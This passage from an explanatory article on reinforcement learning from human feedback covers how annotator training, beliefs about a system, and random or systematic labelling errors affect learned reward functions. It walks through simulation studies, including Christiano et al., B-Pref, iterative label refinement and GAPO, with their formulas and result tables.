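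Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains why training in judging decisions didn't transfer to the second game. The calculation is harder than adding up points, and people who had to learn it reported more trouble concentrating. But even without training, people's answers in that game fitted the decision rule fairly well, which left less room for training to improve them.

A better fit didn't always produce a better reward function. When people learned to add up points and then judged clips from the same game, the algorithm learned a worse reward function than it did from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the points rule, which can leave the reward function ambiguous. Their conclusion that all the training improved the learned reward functions is therefore too broad.

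Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their preferences, not what those people want. Their experiments can't really test this, because the researchers told participants how many points each thing was worth. When the goal is fixed, training can correct a misunderstanding of the question. On real tasks, people bring their own goals, and the same training could replace their judgment.

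For example, a developer could teach annotators to choose the summary with fewer factual errors. This would help people who already care most about accuracy but get distracted by fluent prose. But someone who would accept a small error for a much clearer summary would have to choose against their own preference. In both cases agreement would rise and the answers would fit the model better, so neither measure shows whether the rule corrected a mistake or suppressed an opinion. The developer could partly check this by asking the annotators to set the rule aside and say whether they like the summaries the trained model writes.

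Learning something about the AI system can also change people's answers. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a self-driving car obeying the rules, another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious ways of driving the same route, all of them legal.

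People who had seen the crash chose the cautious option more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is more cautious about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people reported extremely high confidence in.

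Choosing the cautious route isn't necessarily an error or a sign of different values, because a fast route close to an obstacle is a good choice only if the car doesn't drift. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limitations. Accurate information can correct false beliefs about the system while leaving people free to decide how much risk is worth taking to save time.

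## Simulations: what errors of each kind do to training

The harm from mistakes depends on how common they are and on how a developer trains a model on them. Suppose people who write summaries of the bridge report and people who compare summaries are both wrong 20% of the time, at random. A model that imitates the writers closely will also write a bad summary about 20% of the time. A reward model trained on the comparisons will learn that the better summary wins 80% of the time, so it will still give that summary the higher score. With enough data, a model optimised for that score could write a good summary every time.

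If the people comparing summaries instead always make the same mistake, such as preferring a false figure to no figure, the reward model gives false figures a high score. The optimised model may then put them in every summary, even if annotators chose wrongly in only 20% of pairs. A model that imitates writers who include false figures in 20% of their summaries would do so in only about 20% of its own.

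To test how each kind of error affects training, researchers simulate the annotator. A program answers according to a known reward function, the researchers add errors to its answers, and they measure how much worse the trained model becomes. This is hard to do with real annotators, because researchers seldom know which answers are wrong and can't raise the error rate in one format while keeping everything else the same.

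### From random slips to errors on close pairs

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between clips of one or two seconds. When fitting the reward model, they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Since half of all random answers are right, this adds an error rate of 5% even on the easiest pairs:

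$$P(A \text{ over } B) = 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))} + 0.05.$$

Suppose clip A is worth ten points more than clip B, and someone picks B by accident. The plain Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$ gives this answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip can outweigh many correct answers. The adjustment raises the probability to 5%.

The 10% was assumed, not measured. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes it as the error rate of a simulated annotator, but Christiano and colleagues' simulated annotator never made a mistake, and they compared real people against it. On most of their Atari games, human labels worked as well as the same number of perfect labels, or slightly less well, and often about as well as 40% fewer perfect labels. If a label's value in training were proportional to its information in bits, an error rate of 8% would explain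 a 40% loss. The researchers also mention other possible causes, such as contractors disagreeing with one another or working at an uneven pace. They trained on human feedback only once per game.

Later simulations made some errors more likely on close pairs. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared several simulated annotators on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One gave the wrong answer on 10% of pairs, however obvious the right answer was. Another followed the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and so made most of its mistakes on close pairs. Two learning algorithms did fairly well when the answers were all correct, but often did poorly with either of these annotators. The experiment doesn't show which pattern of errors is worse, because the Boltzmann annotator's error rate depends on the scale of the rewards in each task.

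Lee and colleagues also found that, on the harder walking task, the algorithms learned more from an annotator who called close pairs a tie than from one who always picked the better clip. This is a reason to offer a tie option even to annotators who could tell the difference.

### One noise level for six kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* extends this approach beyond comparisons. Its researchers simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments: six simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, one robot arm, and three driving tasks. Each dataset contained 10,000 clips of up to 50 time steps, or 10,000 clusters of similar moments. The researchers generated the feedback as follows:

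| Feedback | How the program produces it | How the researchers add noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and scores each clip from 1 to 10 | Shift the score at random |
| Comparison | Picks the clip with the higher total reward | Shift both totals at random, then pick again |
| Demonstration | Records an expert program doing the task | Distort the recorded positions and actions |
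| Correction | Pairs a clip with an expert's better attempt from the same starting point | Shift both totals at random, then pick again |
| Description | Gives a cluster of similar moments its average reward | Shift the score at random |
| Descriptive comparison | Picks the cluster with the higher average reward | Shift both averages at random, then pick again |

The descriptions are numbers attached to a kind of situation, so they are closer to ratings than to written feedback. The simulation has no text that a model could misread.

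A single setting controls the noise in all six. The paper calls it β, but here a larger value means more mistakes. For ratings, comparisons and descriptions, the setting is the typical size of the random shift as a share of the whole range, and the researchers redraw any shift that would take a value outside it. For demonstrations, it is a share of the normal variation in the recorded data.

The same setting doesn't mean the same error rate. The researchers' formula gives these results for a clip that deserves a score in the middle of the scale, and for two example pairs:

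| Noise level | Average error of a middling rating | Wrong choice, rewards at 40% and 60% of the range | Wrong choice, rewards at 10% and 90% of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 points | 8% | almost never |
| 0.25 | 1.7 points | 31% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 points | 44% | 27% |

At a noise level of 0.5, choices on the closer pair are barely better than guessing, while a rating near the middle of the scale is off by about two points out of ten. The scheme doesn't ensure that these two errors are equally severe or equally common in people. The experiment therefore tests how sensitive each format is to added noise, not how often people make mistakes in it.

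### How each kind of feedback degrades

The researchers first checked how closely each learned reward function matched the true one. Noise reduced the match most for ratings and comparisons, and less for descriptions and demonstrations. However, the reward functions learned from demonstrations matched the true one less well to begin with.

The training method probably explains part of this. The reward model was trained to score demonstrations above random behaviour, and even a badly distorted recording of an expert may look better than random movement. A description gives the reward model a score for a single typical moment, while a rating gives it one number for up to 50 time steps, from which it must infer which steps account for the score. Descriptions would be hard to collect from people, however, because a person would have to see and judge each cluster, which is an average of many positions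 and actions.

The researchers then trained programs with the noisy reward functions in six of the ten environments, three times at each noise level. The programs often performed well even when the reward function had become much less accurate, and several kinds of feedback worked about equally well. Descriptions were the most robust to noise overall. Noise had a large effect on training with them only in the swimming task, where it improved the result. Moderate noise also sometimes improved training with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise makes the reward model less likely to rely too much on tiny differences between clips.

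This robustness may be partly because the noise mostly preserves the order of the clips. At a noise level of 0.5, a clip that deserves a 10 gets 6.6 on average and one that deserves a 1 gets 4.4. The averages are much too close together, but a reward model trained on thousands of scores can still learn which clip is better.

The accuracy of a reward function was also a poor predictor of how well the trained program performed. In the task with a simulated human body, programs came close to expert performance even though their reward functions matched the true one badly. In the task with a four-legged robot, the reward functions matched well but the programs performed poorly. Measuring only how errors affect the reward model can therefore give a wrong estimate of how much they affect performance.

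The artificial errors are also milder than real ones in some respects. The researchers left out pairs with almost equal rewards, on which people are least consistent. They acknowledge that their scheme may underestimate human error on comparisons, because people also misclick or misunderstand the task when a pair has a clear winner. For demonstrations, they distorted a finished recording without replaying it. A person who drops a mug halfway through has to continue from that new situation, but the rest of the simulated recording continues as though the mug were still in the hand.

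The simulation results can still be useful if someone measures human errors separately. If people's demonstrations are much noisier than their comparisons, as they were in Ghosal and colleagues' fast grid game, a developer should look at the results for demonstrations at a high noise level alongside those for comparisons at a low one.

### A small language model as the annotator

Before turning to the human workers described earlier, Ye and colleagues generated errors by using a small language model as the annotator and a larger one as the student. They trained the small model on correct answers to half of the questions, then had it write demonstrations for the other half, where it made many mistakes. They trained a second copy to choose between two answers. These errors are more realistic than random ones in one respect, since a model that has learned to solve a kind of problem incorrectly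 will get many similar problems wrong.

They tested this on school maths problems, database queries, and a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse. The models had 2, 7 or 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In all four combinations of task and model sizes, the larger student model did better than the small model whose demonstrations it copied. The student already had relevant abilities, and the flawed examples brought out some of them. But it also copied mistakes, and it did much worse than a student trained on correct demonstrations.

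The researchers then trained the student further with DPO on the small model's comparisons. This helped little and sometimes made the student worse. DPO with perfect comparisons did improve the student, even when it had first learned from flawed demonstrations.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict over how strongly DPO should penalize the student for departing from its starting model. A weak penalty worked best when the comparisons were perfect, because it allowed large improvements. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty let the student learn the annotator's mistakes, and its accuracy fell. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the student close to a starting model that had already learned the errors in the demonstrations.

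### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Their remedy is iterative label refinement, which they also used with human workers. It replaces a demonstration with a model's answer if the annotator prefers that answer. The new answers come from models that weren't trained on the demonstrations they might replace, so they can't repeat mistakes memorised from them. Each round replaces at most 15% of the dataset. They train a new student after each round, so it doesn't have to stay close to the old one.

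The maths results for the 2-billion-parameter annotator and the 7-billion-parameter student show the difference:

| Method | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| DPO, comparing new answers with the original demonstrations | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| Robust DPO, which corrects for random errors | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Conservative DPO, which also allows for label errors | 35.9% | 35.3% |
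| Repairing the demonstrations | 36.5% | 37.9% |

In the second row, DPO gets the same kind of comparison as the repair method. The repair method still did better, so its advantage doesn't come only from asking about different pairs. Replacing demonstrations without consulting the annotator lowered performance on every task, so the comparisons mattered too.

Ye and colleagues say that the demonstrations will improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. That is true only if the new answers are at least as good as the old ones. Let $q$ be the share of original demonstrations that are right and $p$ the share of new answers that are right. If these are independent, the annotator's accuracy has to be above

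$$\frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p) + p(1-q)}.$$

When $p$ and $q$ are equal, the annotator has to be right 50% of the time. If 60% of the originals but only 40% of the new answers are right, this rises to 69%, because there are more right answers to lose than to gain.

The experiments also don't show whether other preference methods would fail. All the alternatives the researchers tried were versions of DPO, not the usual three-step form of RLHF, which trains a separate reward model and then optimises against it. The simulated annotator may also have been unusually bad at comparing answers, because it was trained on pairs that always included a correct answer but often had to judge pairs in which both might be wrong.

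### Random and systematic label errors

Robust DPO failed in that experiment even though it comes with a mathematical guarantee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula. If $L$ is the ordinary training loss for a recorded choice, $L'$ the loss for the opposite choice, and $\epsilon$ the probability that a label is wrong, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)L - \epsilon L'}{1 - 2\epsilon}.$$

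With an error rate of 10%, this is $1.125L - 0.125L'$. Averaged over right and wrong labels, it equals the loss that correct labels would have given. At an error rate of 50%, the denominator is zero and that loss can't be recovered. The guarantee holds only if every label is equally likely to be wrong, which isn't the case when the labels come from a small model that reliably misjudges one kind of maths problem.

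Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained a small language model on a public dataset of human preferences after reversing some of the labels, either at random or in a way that favoured shorter replies. They measured how often the trained model agreed with test labels. The table includes Dr. DPO, an existing method for noisy labels, and their own method, GAPO, which gives less weight to a pair if a small change to the model would greatly weaken its preference.

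| Errors and method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, DPO | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 57.0% |
| Random, Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| Random, GAPO | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 59.8% |
| By length, DPO | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| By length, Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 44.9% |
| By length, GAPO | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered DPO's score by one point. Reversing 10% by length lowered it by almost twelve, to near the level of guessing. To see how this can happen, suppose the longer reply wins 55% of pairs. Reversing 10% of all labels at random reduces this to 54%. Reversing the same number only in pairs that the longer reply had won reduces it to 45%, so the model learns to prefer shorter replies.

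The exact size of the effect is uncertain. DPO did slightly better with 20% of labels reversed by length than with 10%, which suggests that chance affected the results. The original labels also contain human errors, so even a perfect model wouldn't agree with all of them.

Systematic errors sometimes do no more harm than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Shifting the labels consistently along the scale hardly affected the results. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% when 25% of the labels were replaced with random ones, and 75.7% when 50% were. Random labels are sometimes right, so the 25% and 50% are not error rates. A consistent shift changes how strong each preference looks but mostly doesn't change which response is preferred. Cho and colleagues' reversals did change which response was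 preferred, according to a feature that the model could easily learn.

### Where simulated errors differ from human ones

To use these results, a developer needs to know which errors real annotators make, but estimates of the error rate conflict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real label noise at 5% to 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, the human-labelled dataset that Cho and colleagues also used. If errors that common were random and independent, two annotators would agree on only 52% of pairs. Annotators in early RLHF projects agreed on 63% to 77%, so the higher estimate may include differences of taste.

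The paper behind the 39% estimate also argues that errors in preference data depend on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adds that annotators may lack the knowledge to judge a reply, and that reward models often give too much weight to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual accuracy. It proposes a version of the Bradley-Terry model that accounts for how well an annotator can judge each answer. In its test, this increased the weight the model gave to facts. None of the noise settings in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* would produce errors that depend on the item in this way, because the random shifts are unrelated to what a clip contains.

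The simulated annotators can also be worse than people. In Ye and colleagues' human study, workers under time pressure seemed to compare answers much more reliably than the small model did, although their demonstrations were also poor. The simulations therefore show that DPO can fail when comparisons are bad, but not whether people's comparisons are bad enough to cause this.

People can even give more useful feedback than a simulated annotator that always follows the task's reward. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright, and the robot learned significantly better from their choices than from comparisons that always favoured the clip with the higher reward. In a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, even before it earned points, and the program learned more than one trained on the real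 score. A simulation that defines the right answer by reward or score would count some of these helpful choices as mistakes.
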